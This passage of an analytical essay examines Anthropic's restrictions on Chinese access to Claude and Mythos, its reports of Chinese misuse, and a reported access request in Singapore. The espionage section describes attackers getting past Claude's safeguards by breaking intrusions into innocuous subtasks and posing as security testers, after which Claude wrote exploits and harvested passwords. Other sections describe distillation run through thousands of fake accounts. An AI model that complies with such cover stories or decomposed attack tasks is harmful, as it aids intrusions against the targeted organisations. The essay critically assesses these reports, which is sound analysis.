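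According to the October statement, Anthropic's annualised revenue had grown from $1 billion to $7 billion in nine months. If the executive meant $200 million to $300 million a year, the loss came to about 3% to 4% of the $7 billion, or roughly two weeks' growth at that pace. The loss was real but affordable, and it may have been smaller than forecast because some Chinese companies apparently kept using Claude through workarounds.

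### Does exclusion strengthen Chinese rivals?

Economists and engineers made this objection to chip controls long before it applied to Claude. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) argued that the controls might be speeding up Chinese progress, because engineers short of chips were learning to use them more efficiently.

Anthropic replied that Beijing was investing heavily in its own chip industry years before the controls began, so the controls did not create that ambition. It added that efficient methods cannot replace computing power, because researchers discover them by running large numbers of experiments. The paper also quoted an executive at a large Chinese cloud company who called the effect of supplying restricted American chips "huge, really huge". The executive had little reason to flatter American policy, so this is better evidence than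 official Chinese statements that the controls are futile. In a footnote to his January 2026 essay, Amodei conceded that the controls could not delay China by more than a few years, because China would eventually build its own chips.

These replies are about hardware and don't apply well to the ownership rule. China cannot yet make enough advanced chips, but it has capable models of its own. A Chinese-owned firm that loses Claude can switch to DeepSeek or Alibaba the same day, and its fees help pay for a competitor's next model. Anthropic's best answer is that a rival gains more from distilling Claude than from a few extra customers. The objection is weaker for Mythos Preview, which had no Chinese equivalent to switch to in April 2026.

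The restrictions may also help Chinese laboratories keep their staff. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) describes a blog post by Liu Shengyu, a DeepSeek researcher, that spread widely in China that September. Liu did not want Anthropic to control the most advanced AI and gave this as a reason for choosing DeepSeek and staying there. Readers on Chinese technology forums mostly agreed. Liu objected to concentrated power and closed models in general, so it is unclear how much the sales ban contributed.

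### Chinese staff and Gulf investors

The ban and the language around it also affected people inside Anthropic. Yao Shunyu, a Chinese physicist who had worked on Claude, left for Google DeepMind in the autumn of 2025 and attributed about 40% of the decision to Anthropic's "anti-China statements", but added that most employees probably did not share that view. One resignation is weak evidence of a wider loss of talent, but the field relies heavily on researchers born in China, which Anthropic's statement had called an "adversarial nation".

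Anthropic says it objects to China's government, not its people. In January 2026, Amodei denied any "animus" towards China and wrote that Chinese citizens were the most likely victims of AI-enabled repression. The essay *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination* responds that a government that mainly threatens its own citizens is a strange reason to arm another government. Amodei would presumably reply that a country far ahead in AI could also dominate its neighbours.

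Anthropic's legal premise raises a further difficulty because Article 7 binds Chinese citizens as well as organisations, and Carlsson concludes that it applies to them abroad. Taken literally, the premise would give Anthropic the same reason to distrust a Chinese engineer in San Francisco as a Chinese subsidiary in Singapore. The company's public rules depend instead on location and ownership. The US government did restrict access by nationality in June 2026. Its order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 barred foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees, as two Chinese scholars noted in Fudan University's *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026).

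Critics also see a contradiction in Anthropic's finances. On 2 September 2025, two days before the statement on China, the company announced a $13 billion funding round whose investors included the Qatar Investment Authority, the sovereign wealth fund of a monarchy. Amodei had prepared his staff for this in a July message that leaked to Wired. He admitted that Gulf money would probably enrich dictators and said he was not happy about it. But he distinguished a purely financial investment from handing an authoritarian government part of the AI supply chain.

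The distinction is reasonable, because a small shareholder gets a share of the profits but no chips, no weights and no say over who may use Claude. Anthropic's own ownership rule is also based on control, not on any foreign stake. The distinction is harder to defend if the company comes to depend on the same investor for its next funding round. Amodei was also wary of very large data centres in countries with weak legal safeguards, whose governments could seize them, though he ranked this well below the danger from China. The same ranking explains why Anthropic can sell Claude in Vietnam and Turkmenistan, which have no companies that might overtake American laboratories. Anthropic's policy therefore follows the combination of autocracy and AI strength much more closely than autocracy alone.

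### Self-interest and sincerity

That combination also describes Anthropic's most serious foreign competitors, which is why many Chinese analysts look for a commercial motive. In the Fudan article, Yao Xu and Guo Borui argued that Amodei's June essay served several business purposes: it advertised Anthropic's safety work to investors before the share sale, favoured testing rules that the company could meet more cheaply than smaller rivals could, and might repair relations with the Trump administration. They also wrote that safety and profit could reinforce each other.

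Anthropic had aligned itself with Washington's strategy towards China, but if it hoped for favourable treatment in return, it did not get it. Two days after the essay, Washington restricted the company's newest models, which complicated Yao and Guo's last point. They concluded that a company which ties itself to national strategy may be harmed by doing so.

Zhang thinks Chinese readers tend to underestimate how sincerely people like Amodei believe what they write. A Chinese contact who worked around AI was baffled to hear that Amodei's case for chip controls rested on a belief in democracy and in powerful AI, and asked whether there was really nothing else. Zhang says analysts who study balance sheets miss the conviction behind the policy, but does not claim that the policy is free of business interest.

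We can't tell from Anthropic's published reasons whether it barred companies like Alibaba and ByteDance out of conviction or self-interest, since both would lead to the same policy. Firms that don't threaten Anthropic are a better test. If it had cared only about beating Chinese AI developers, it could have kept selling Claude to Chinese-owned retailers and hotels. It barred them too and gave up the income, which makes sense if it took the argument about compulsion seriously, but would also make sense if it wanted credit in Washington for a clean break with China. Its slowness in enforcing its rules in Hong Kong suggests that whatever convictions it had did not always outweigh convenience.

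Anthropic made its September 2025 argument seven months before the meeting in Singapore, so it did not invent the argument to justify turning down the think tank. The May 2026 paper, which discussed a lead of 12 to 24 months and warned about a Chinese Mythos, appeared after the refusal. Anthropic may already have been thinking along those lines in April, but by May it also had a decision to defend.

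## What Anthropic reported about Chinese misuse of Claude

Before the meeting in Singapore, Anthropic had published two long accounts of Chinese misuse of Claude. In November 2025, it wrote that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used the model to break into companies and government agencies. In February 2026, it accused three Chinese AI developers of distilling Claude. Both accounts predate the refusal, so Anthropic cannot have written them to defend it, but they rest on records that only Anthropic can see.

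### Ordinary use, forbidden use and distillation

A programmer in Shanghai who uses Claude through an account registered in Japan to build a shopping app breaks Anthropic's regional policy, even if they pay full price and do the same work as a colleague in Osaka. A hacker in Osaka who used Claude to rob a bank would comply with that policy but break Anthropic's rules against harmful use.

Distillation breaks Anthropic's ban on using Claude to train competing models, which also applies to American companies. It is hard to spot because each request may look harmless. *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (Anthropic, 2026) gives the example of a prompt that asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning in full. This would be unremarkable from one customer, but Anthropic treats it as distillation when hundreds of coordinated accounts send variations of the prompt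 tens of thousands of times, all aimed at the same narrow ability.

### The espionage campaign

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that the company detected in mid-September 2025. This discovery cannot have prompted Anthropic's ownership rule, which was announced earlier that month, but an earlier case may have contributed. The company said in August that Chinese hackers had used its AI against telecoms providers and government databases in Vietnam, according to The Star's *Anthropic says Chinese hackers used its AI in online attack* (2025).

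The September operation targeted roughly 30 organisations, including large technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic did not name them. It confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions, which VentureBeat put at four.

The hackers chose the targets and built a framework around Claude Code. The framework split each intrusion into small technical tasks and handed them to several copies of Claude, so no single task revealed the purpose. The hackers also told Claude they worked for a legitimate security firm and were testing a client's defences. Claude then mapped the target's systems, looked for weaknesses, wrote and tested exploits, collected passwords, and sorted stolen data by its value to an intelligence service. In one typical sequence, Claude worked for one to four hours and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results and approving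 the attack.

Anthropic estimated, from the pace and volume of requests, that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work. This figure seems to leave out building the framework, which Jacob Klein, who leads the company's threat intelligence team, called the hardest part. He said people did it. Anthropic's public summary said that humans made perhaps four to six important decisions per intrusion campaign. In CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, Klein estimated that the operation would have needed a team of about ten without Claude.

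Claude also sometimes reported passwords that did not work or presented public information as a secret discovery, so the hackers had to check its results. Anthropic considered these errors an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

### Who was behind it

Anthropic had "high confidence" that the hackers were a Chinese state-sponsored group, but it published no grounds for this. Klein told CyberScoop that the group's infrastructure and behaviour overlapped with those of known Chinese state hackers, and that its targets matched what China's Ministry of State Security would want. He also said that the hackers mostly worked from nine to six, took weekends off and apparently stopped for a Chinese holiday, and that there was more evidence he could not disclose.

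The working hours suggest people with office jobs in China, but they could work for either a private contractor or a ministry. The overlap with known groups could be much stronger evidence, but outsiders can't assess it without the technical details. MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of hacking groups and methods, more cautiously attributes the campaign to a "likely China nexus" actor, without asserting state sponsorship. The House Committee on Homeland Security's *Homeland Republicans Request Anthropic, Google, Quantum Xchange Testimony* (2025) accepted that China was responsible but called the operation only "partially autonomous".

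Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, found it odd that Chinese state hackers would choose an American model whose maker was likely to notice them. She suggested to CyberScoop that they wanted to be seen, as a message to Washington. But Logan Graham, who runs Anthropic's team for testing dangerous abilities, told Congress that the group had invested heavily in evading the company's safeguards and detection, according to IAPP's *US House subcommittees explore cybersecurity implications of AI, quantum computing*. Hackers who wanted publicity would have little reason to do that. Perhaps they found Claude better than the alternatives and accepted the risk.

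The Chinese government denied the accusation the day after Anthropic made it. In the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian's Regular Press Conference on November 14, 2025* (2025), Lin said he was not familiar with the specifics, dismissed "groundless accusations" made without evidence, and said that China opposes hacking and fights it under the law. His denial was general and offered no other account of who was responsible. Lin had a point about the lack of published evidence, but that does not make the accusation false.

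### Why security researchers were sceptical

Investigators who describe a hacking campaign usually publish "indicators of compromise", such as the attackers' tools and computer addresses, so that other organisations can search their own systems for the same traces. The University of Melbourne's *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* contrasted Anthropic's silence on these details with what government agencies had recently published about Chinese state espionage.

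Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, complained that defenders could not act on Anthropic's account and that existing products could detect the techniques it described. Klein replied that the company had shared indicators privately with technology firms, research laboratories and other partners. Some specialists could therefore check the claims, but the public does not know what they concluded.

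Other critics questioned the company's motives. Daniel Card, another security researcher, called the announcement a "marketing stunt" in heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack*. The Stack reported that Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told a US senator he was "being played by people who want regulatory capture", meaning companies that seek rules that hurt competitors.

In TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked*, Dan Tentler, founder of the security company Phobos Group, refused to believe that attackers could get AI models to do things that nobody else could. His factual objection is less convincing now that Claude Opus 4.6 has got halfway, on average, through the AI Security Institute's simulated network attack. The hackers had an older model in September 2025, but they also had skilled people to guide it.

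Jen Easterly, a former head of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), credited Anthropic for disclosing the attacks but wanted to know which tasks AI had sped up and how often people had to step in. Anthropic's figures aren't enough to fully answer those questions. Without samples of the prompts, code and failures, outsiders can't judge how much worse the group would have done with ordinary hacking tools.

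### The distillation campaigns

On 23 February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, each a request and a reply.

| Laboratory | Exchanges | Share of total | What it sought | How Anthropic identified it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Just under 1% | Written-out reasoning, grading of answers, replies that would pass censorship | Request data that led to specific researchers |
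| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | About a fifth | Coding, data analysis, tool use, control of a computer, image analysis | Request data that matched senior employees' public profiles |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Nearly four-fifths | Coding and tool use by AI agents | Request data, infrastructure, and timing that matched its product plans |

DeepSeek was the best known of the three and ran by far the smallest campaign, but it chose its requests carefully. It asked Claude to reconstruct the reasoning behind finished answers, which makes good training material for a reasoning model. It also had Claude grade answers against set criteria, so that the grades could guide another model's training. Finally, it asked for harmless-sounding replies to questions about dissidents and party leaders, probably to teach its own models to steer users away from those subjects.

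Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new version of Claude during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. This shift is hard to explain as ordinary use by unrelated customers.

The case against the three laboratories is better documented than the case against the hackers. Anthropic named the companies, explained how it had identified each one, and said that in some cases other firms had seen the same actors on their own platforms. Just Security, which accepted the accusations, noted that OpenAI had told a congressional committee that DeepSeek employees got around OpenAI's restrictions to harvest its models' answers. OpenAI was drawing on its own records, but like Anthropic, it competes with DeepSeek. Outsiders cannot check the identifications from Anthropic's description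 of the evidence or its example prompt.

Anthropic also claimed that the laboratories' rapid progress depended "in significant part" on abilities taken from American models. A count of exchanges cannot establish this without a comparison between a Chinese model and a version trained without Claude's answers, which Anthropic did not have. The claim also supported Anthropic's argument for chip controls. If Chinese laboratories had advanced by copying American models, their success did not prove that the controls had failed, and tighter controls would limit the copying because distillation on this scale requires advanced chips.

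Fortune (2026) questioned how illicit distillation differs from standard industry practice, since AI companies routinely distil their own models to make cheaper versions. It also mentioned Anthropic's own $1.5 billion copyright settlement. The company's past conduct makes it less sympathetic, but does not affect whether the three laboratories used false accounts.

### Later evidence from September 2026

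On 10 September 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) accused seven Chinese laboratories of distillation on a far larger scale than it had previously reported. It attributed over 151 million exchanges to Alibaba and 23 million to Moonshot between May and July, and 12.1 million to DeepSeek in two weeks of July. It attributed 3.4 million to Zhipu (known abroad as Z.ai) and 400,000 to Xiaomi, each over about three weeks. SenseTime had bought records of other people's conversations with Claude, and MiniMax had set up its own resale service through a shell company, apparently to collect such records.

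Moonshot and DeepSeek had also passed some of their customers' requests to Claude and presented its answers as their own. Their totals therefore include ordinary work by customers who did not know they were using Claude. Anthropic judged that one Moonshot customer was probably affiliated with the Chinese army. That customer asked what appeared to be a Chinese model to analyse surveillance footage of one person, and Moonshot passed the request to Claude.

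This partly supports Anthropic's September 2025 warning that Chinese companies with access to Claude could end up serving the military. But Anthropic based that warning on laws that compel companies to cooperate, whereas Moonshot seems to have forwarded the request for commercial reasons. Claude was also used more directly for military purposes. It coded 16 tools for suppressing air defences, with Taiwan as the target, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese military researchers and tech giants caught using Claude*.

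The September findings slightly weaken one part of the 2025 espionage case. Anthropic had described the 2025 hackers as well resourced and professionally coordinated, which suggested a state. It later wrote that sophistication was no longer a reliable sign of who was behind an attack, because AI gave small groups abilities that only states used to have. In a new case, Chinese-speaking hackers had targeted about fifty organisations, and Anthropic identified two of the hackers as undergraduates. Klein's other reasons for suspecting the Chinese state do not depend on the hackers' skill.

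Two days before Anthropic published these findings, three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026), made similar accusations in a joint advisory on distillation by Chinese AI companies. They named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax and Z.ai, all of which Anthropic also accused, and added a sixth company, StepFun. They wrote that the companies acted "likely with Chinese government awareness", a weaker charge than acting on government orders, and did not explain how they knew.

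The advisory offers only partial confirmation. The agencies have intelligence sources that Anthropic lacks, but they did not separate their own findings from information AI companies supplied. Anthropic says it shares its findings with the authorities. Some of the agencies' dates are also wrong. They listed GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 in late September.

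The agencies called distillation the core of the Chinese companies' AI development, citing the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. But the volume of copying does not show how much it improved the models, a problem that also applies to Anthropic's similar claim in February.

### What Anthropic can see

Anthropic can see the requests, timing and payment details of every account on its own service, so it is well placed to count exchanges and notice when thousands of accounts act together. Linking those accounts to a company or a government takes more inference. Anthropic acknowledged in 2025 that it could see only how people used Claude. It could not see the hackers' other tools, and it cannot see a training run in Beijing except where the laboratory uses Claude to manage it. Its claims about how much Claude helped are therefore weaker than its counts of exchanges and accounts.

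Anthropic also benefits from these reports, which make Claude look powerful and Chinese competitors look like imitators, and which support the policies it wants from the US government. But it also admitted that hackers had fooled Claude with a simple cover story and that tens of thousands of false accounts had got past its checks, which reflects badly on a company that markets itself on safety. Anthropic probably did not invent the incidents, but it had reasons to choose the most alarming interpretation of them.

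Readers have to take much of Anthropic's account on trust, as a small correction shows. Anthropic first wrote that Claude had made thousands of requests per second at the peak of the espionage campaign. The next day it corrected this to thousands of requests in total, often several per second. Experts might have found the original figure implausible, but only someone with the logs could have corrected it.

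### How well the regional limits worked

All the laboratories that Anthropic accused are headquartered in China, so the location rule had excluded them from the start, even without the ownership rule. They gained access anyway, generally through resellers that ran large networks of false accounts. One network had more than 20,000 accounts at once. When Anthropic closed a group of nearly 5,000 accounts that Alibaba was using, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to another group. Anthropic never explained how the Chinese state group behind the 2025 hacking had obtained accounts.

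The limits made access more expensive and less dependable. They also gave Anthropic grounds to close an account without proving that its owner had done anything else wrong. In May 2026 the company used the regional policy to ban researchers who were redesigning toxins under a state programme in an unsupported country. The work could have led to medicines or weapons, and Anthropic's safety filters had let most of it through.

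The jump from 16 million exchanges to Alibaba's 151 million may mean that evasion was getting worse, but Anthropic gave no time period for the February total, and better detection would also have raised the later one. No one can calculate what share of forbidden use the company stops, because it can count only the use it detects.

By April 2026, Anthropic had good reason to think that location rules would not stop a determined Chinese organisation from using a model on general sale. It also believed that a model weaker than Mythos Preview had already helped Chinese state hackers break into several organisations. Both are reasons to choose the users of a model like Mythos Preview one by one. Anthropic wrote in September that it had seen no attempts to distil Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, although there were separate suspicions of Chinese access to Mythos. The absence of observed attempts may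 be due as much to the small number of approved users as to any lack of interest.

The hackers and laboratories in Anthropic's accounts all concealed who they were, whereas the think tank's representative in Singapore reportedly asked for access in person. The conduct of the hackers and laboratories is good evidence that some Chinese organisations would misuse a powerful model, but it does little to show what the think tank intended to do with one, so it is a less direct reason to refuse the think tank.

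## What was reported about the request in Singapore

In April 2026 the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American foreign-policy institute, hosted a closed-door meeting between American and Chinese AI experts in Singapore. According to The New York Times, a representative of a Chinese think tank pressed Anthropic staff there for access to Mythos Preview, and the staff refused. The newspaper relied on unnamed sources and published its report in the second week of May, days before Donald Trump met Xi Jinping in Beijing.

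Matt Sheehan, the Carnegie senior fellow who organised the meeting, seems to be the only person connected with it who has spoken about it under his own name. He defended the dialogue but would not discuss what anyone had said there. His response supports the report that the meeting took place, but it neither confirms nor contradicts the account of the request.

### One newspaper report and its copies

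Nearly all coverage of the episode retells the Times report. Telecom Live's *‘Chinese request’ to Anthropic for the AI model that has scared banks* carries The Times of India's version of that report, and Vocolife's *Mythos AI* is an AI-generated summary of the same Indian article. The European Conservative's *Anthropic Rejects Chinese Access to Restricted “Mythos” AI Model* credits the American newspaper directly. All three articles depend on the same original report, so they don't independently confirm it.

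The news aggregator Ground News credits a different outlet, the newsletter Geopolitechs, with breaking the story. But a long Geopolitechs article from early May, *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?*, by someone who takes part in such meetings, doesn't mention the request, so it cannot serve as a second source.

| Claim | Who made it | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Carnegie hosted an unofficial US–China meeting in Singapore in April | The Times; Sheehan defended the dialogue | Well supported |
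| A Chinese think tank representative asked for access to Mythos Preview | The Times, from unnamed sources | Probably true, but only one newspaper's reporting supports it |
| Anthropic refused | The Times, from unnamed sources | Very likely, since its rules already excluded institutes in mainland China |
| Anthropic refused "on the spot" | The European Conservative | Doubtful |
| Beijing had approved the request | One or more unnamed US officials, through the Times | An opinion with no published basis |

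Telecom Live wrote that the representative "cornered" Anthropic's officials and "pushed for access", while The European Conservative wrote that the representative "approached" the company. Both outlets were rewording the same report, so their choice of verbs is poor evidence of how forceful the request was.

The timing of the refusal matters more, because if Anthropic's staff refused immediately, they were probably applying a rule they already knew. A delay would have given them time to consult their head office or officials in Washington. However, only The European Conservative described the refusal as immediate, and it was careless with a checkable figure. It wrote that only 40 "elite" American and British institutions had access to the model, but Anthropic had given access to roughly 50 organisations.

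The accounts also differ on who thought Beijing had approved the request. Telecom Live attributed this view to "US officials", while the Japanese news site GIGAZINE attributed it to a single official. It is safer to assume that the view came from one official.

### How Track 2 dialogues work

The Singapore meeting was a Track 2 dialogue, which brings together former officials and experts who do not represent their governments. Track 1 refers to official talks between governments, and Track 1.5 to meetings that mix officials with outsiders. In *From Geneva* (Hass and Edelman, 2026), two former US officials discuss a dialogue on AI and national security that the Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University in Beijing have run for seven years. Edelman says participants can explore ideas while their governments keep "total deniability". The governments can later adopt an idea or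 ignore it.

The setting in Singapore was not unusual. According to Kimmel's *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety*, Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation based in Beijing, has counted 12 unofficial AI dialogues between China and the West. Some meet in third countries, and DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI* (2024) describes one example. Company staff also attend such meetings. The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy Consensus Agreement* (2025) lists industry experts alongside academics, think tank researchers and former officials at a meeting in Beijing, and describes the discussions as off the record. If Carnegie followed a similar practice, Sheehan could not have discussed the request without breaking the terms of attendance.

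The request itself was more unusual. The Geopolitechs article gives a first-hand account of American participants in Track 2 talks proposing joint work on testing, safety evaluation and technical standards, which they argued would not necessarily require sharing core models or sensitive technical details. A Chinese participant who asked to use Mythos Preview wanted more than that, though hosted access would still have been less than a copy of the model.

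*A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (Sheehan, July 2026) also favoured limits on what the two sides share. Sheehan would leave sensitive subjects to official talks and use Track 2 for the rest. If a technique made a model 25% safer and only 2% more capable, he wrote, Americans would probably want even their adversaries to have it. He was writing about safety techniques and did not mention the Singapore request, but access to a powerful hacking model seems unlikely to pass a similar test unless the Chinese users could be confined to defensive work.

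The same essay helps to explain why he would defend a dialogue that had produced such a request. In his view, these conversations do not depend on trust, because an American who hears a Chinese counterpart describe a risk can often tell whether the other side has thought about it seriously, even without believing its promises. An unwelcome request does not prevent this, and the Americans may even learn something from it about what the other side wants.

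### Chinese think tanks and the state

Chinese think tanks have much less freedom than American ones, which can usually send a researcher to Singapore without asking the White House. *Think Tanks in China's Foreign Policymaking* (2025), from the East Asian Institute at the National University of Singapore, reports that many Chinese foreign-policy organisations look academic or non-governmental but must accept the Communist Party's command of diplomacy. The institute calls them "white glove" institutions, a Chinese expression for a respectable front that acts for someone else.

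War on the Rocks describes 2013 to 2016 as a comparatively open and well-funded period for Chinese researchers, followed by ideological tightening that reduced their autonomy. According to *Whispering advice, roaring praises*, a 2024 report by the German China-research institute MERICS, think tanks that actively support government positions increasingly dominate unofficial forums abroad. Their researchers often deliver Beijing's messages there, but growing bureaucracy and the propaganda authorities' red lines restrict what they can usefully say.

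Foreign participants can learn from these exchanges even when the Chinese side keeps to a script. CSEP's *Chinese Think Tanks in the Xi Jinping Era*, written for Indian policymakers, argues that such exchanges offer insight into the party-state's priorities and let the two sides send signals when official relations are tense. On that view, the Americans in Singapore had reason to take the request as a possible sign of what Beijing wanted, regardless of who had thought of it.

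The degree of state control varies. The China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR), a prominent think tank in Beijing, is at one extreme. *Chinese Think Tank Profiled by DNI Open Source Center* (Aftergood, 2011) quotes a US intelligence profile that describes CICIR as affiliated with China's top intelligence agency. A university research centre usually has looser ties to the government, and its staff may want to study a new model for academic reasons. The accounts of the Singapore meeting do not make clear which kind of institution was involved.

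China's rules on hosting foreign participants also don't show that anyone in Beijing reviewed what the Chinese delegates planned to say at the April meeting. An older Hoover Institution report found that Chinese think tanks and universities needed central government approval to host foreign participants in China, and that the approval process could include vetting the topics. But Carnegie hosted the April meeting outside China. The Chinese delegates may still have needed permission to travel.

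### Did the request come from the Chinese government?

The main evidence for government involvement is the US official's view that Beijing had almost certainly approved the request. "Approved" could mean that someone in Beijing cleared the representative's trip, agreed to a question the think tank had proposed, or told the representative to ask it. Only an instruction would make this a government request in substance, and Beijing could still have denied making it because the meeting was unofficial.

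It is unclear from the retellings whether the official had intelligence about the representative or the think tank, or simply reasoned that a Chinese researcher would not raise such a sensitive matter without permission. That inference would be sensible, but it would rest on the same general knowledge of Chinese think tanks that MERICS and the East Asian Institute provide, so it would not be separate evidence about Singapore.

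The two governments had also held only one dialogue on AI by then, in Geneva in May 2024, according to Geopolitechs. An official in Beijing who wanted to know whether Anthropic might relax its rules had good reason to ask at an unofficial meeting, where a refusal would be less embarrassing. But the lack of official talks also made unofficial meetings more important to researchers with questions of their own.

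Later reporting suggests that the request was consistent with what Chinese officials wanted. The Next Web's *China champions open AI to the world* (2026), which relays a Bloomberg report from that summer, describes officials who feared that Mythos could become an offensive weapon and resented that Anthropic denied China even ordinary use of it. This is weak evidence about the request in April. Some of the resentment may have come from the US government's June restrictions on foreign access to Anthropic's newer models, and officials could have wanted access without sending anyone to ask for it.

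An individual researcher also had reason to ask, because Mythos Preview was the most discussed AI model in the world that month and almost nobody outside a few dozen organisations could try it. A Chinese specialist in AI safety or computer security in the same room as Anthropic employees might well have asked without being told to. This is less likely if the representative came from an institute like CICIR or asked for access on behalf of Chinese agencies.

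It is therefore plausible, and perhaps likely, that someone in the Chinese government knew about the request in advance. But the evidence does not establish that the government made it. Reports describe only a request for access by a Chinese think tank representative, and none mentions a formal demand from a ministry or embassy.

Many headlines went further and attributed the request to China. Vocolife's title refers to "China's Request", although its summary begins with "a Chinese representative" and never mentions a think tank. The Times of India's headline, as it appears on Telecom Live, put "Chinese request" in quotation marks, and the article's first sentence identified the think tank representative. Someone who read only the headlines could easily conclude that Beijing had officially approached Anthropic.

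### Anthropic's reply

All the accounts agree that Anthropic refused, but the retellings of the Times report do not give its reasons. Telecom Live writes only, "The company said no." Anthropic does not seem to have published an explanation. Its staff may have given one in person, since refusing a fellow participant without one would have been abrupt, but none of the accounts repeats it.

One article, *Anthropic Rejects Chinese Push for AI Access, Deepening US-China Technology Rift*, does give reasons for the refusal. It has no named author and appeared on a website with a sports-betting address. It quotes an unnamed source on Anthropic's commitment to national security and attributes a comment to a company spokesperson. The article shows clear signs of having been written by a machine. It presents Mythos as a rival to GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, and claims that the think tank asked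 Anthropic to reconsider its "export control policies", although no company can waive export controls. The quotations do not appear in the accounts that credit the Times. They are too unreliable to use, as are the reasons they attribute to Anthropic.

A real article about a different decision may also cause confusion. The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Cuts Off CCP-Linked Firms From Claude AI* covers a statement, made during Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, about the revenue the company had given up by excluding Chinese-linked firms. Anthropic issued the statement to defend its general policy, before news of the Singapore request, so it does not explain why its staff refused that request.

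### What remains unknown

Several missing facts would change how one interprets the episode:

- Nobody has published the name of the think tank or its representative. A link to an intelligence agency would make the US official's view much more convincing, while a university centre would leave more room for a researcher's own initiative.
- The exact request is unclear. The representative might have wanted an account for a few researchers, a place for Chinese organisations in Project Glasswing, or a supervised test of the model. A request for the weights seems unlikely, because even Anthropic's launch partners did not receive them.
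- The intended users are also unknown. They could have been the think tank's own staff, Chinese companies that wanted to find flaws in their software, or a government agency. Access for the think tank's staff would not necessarily have meant access for the state, but Anthropic would have had difficulty checking who used the account.
- The accounts do not identify who at Anthropic made the decision. The employees in Singapore may have answered on their own authority or passed the request to senior executives. Telecom Live calls them "officials" and gives neither their names nor their positions, so even their seniority is uncertain.

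## Chinese arguments for access and the replies to them

After April 2026, Chinese officials, scholars and security companies mostly discussed Mythos as a danger that China had to prepare for. Fewer complained that Anthropic was denying them access, and officials who did so spoke anonymously. The best argument for access came from private analysts, who worried about the security of ordinary banks, hospitals and power companies.

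### What Chinese officials said

Chinese officials spoke on the record about AI risk in general. In June 2026 Zhou Haibing, a vice-minister of the National Development and Reform Commission, promised that China would control AI risks and explore cooperation on oversight. The next month Xi Jinping told an AI conference in Shanghai that AI must always remain under human control. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* quotes both men, and neither quoted passage mentions Mythos.

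The complaint about access comes from the Bloomberg report of that summer, which relied on unnamed sources. According to OODA Loop's *China is getting more anxious about Mythos before Trump meets Xi*, officials questioned why Anthropic denied China the model "for normal purposes". The phrase could mean everyday programming or repairing software, but only repair would support an argument for access to a restricted hacking model. The Next Web added that officials were drafting countermeasures, such as sanctions on American AI companies, in case Washington acted first. Such measures would hardly hurt Anthropic, which does no business in China.

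A harsher statement came on 30 August from Yuyuantantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV that often signals official thinking. Deccan Chronicle's *China Rebukes Anthropic, Sets Terms for Key US-China AI Dialogue* (2026) reports two of its demands. The United States had to prove that its AI companies were subject to the same safety, disclosure and audit rules before substantive talks could begin. The two countries also had to decide together what counted as a real security threat and what was only technological competition. The second demand bears on access, because China had no say when Anthropic kept Mythos from Chinese users in April, or when Washington cut off foreign access to the company's newest models in June. The reported demands did not include access to Mythos.

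### What scholars and security specialists said

Li Yan, an official at CICIR, a Beijing institute with reported ties to Chinese intelligence, came closest to complaining publicly. In *AI's Mythos Moment Arrives* (Li, 4 June 2026), he described exclusion from the most advanced models as a grave threat to national security and proposed that China rely on its own technology.

Zhou Hongyi, the founder of the security company 360, drew the same conclusion, though he had an obvious commercial reason to frighten his audience. At a conference in June, he called Mythos a "cyber nuclear weapon" and pitched his company's own system, according to Trivium China's *Zhou Hongyi pitches a "Chinese Mythos"* (2026).

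Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) was more interested in talks. On 16 June it co-hosted a seminar on the danger Mythos posed to finance, which nearly 100 people from regulators, banks, brokerages and technology firms attended (Trivium China, *Tsinghua and the regulators huddle over Mythos’ threat to finance*, 2026). Xiao Qian, the centre's deputy director, argued in Foreign Policy that continuing dialogue was a strategic necessity because the risks of advanced models cross borders. Her aim of managing shared risks is much more modest than sharing the model, and she accepted in the Chinese version, *中美应共同推进人工智能安全建设* (Xiao, September 2026), that dialogue would not end the rivalry.

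Chinese technology writers were less hostile to Anthropic than the officials were. ChinaTalk's *Claude Mythos*, a collection of translated reactions from April, describes their mood as slightly grudging respect, although some Chinese users call Claude "anti-China AI". An op-ed in the tech outlet GeekPark defended the decision to withhold the model. A pseudonymous security researcher, "Wen'an", also thought it made sense to let large companies check their own systems first. Another outlet, Founder Park, was more cynical and imagined Anthropic selling "protection" to companies that shared its values.

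### The case for access

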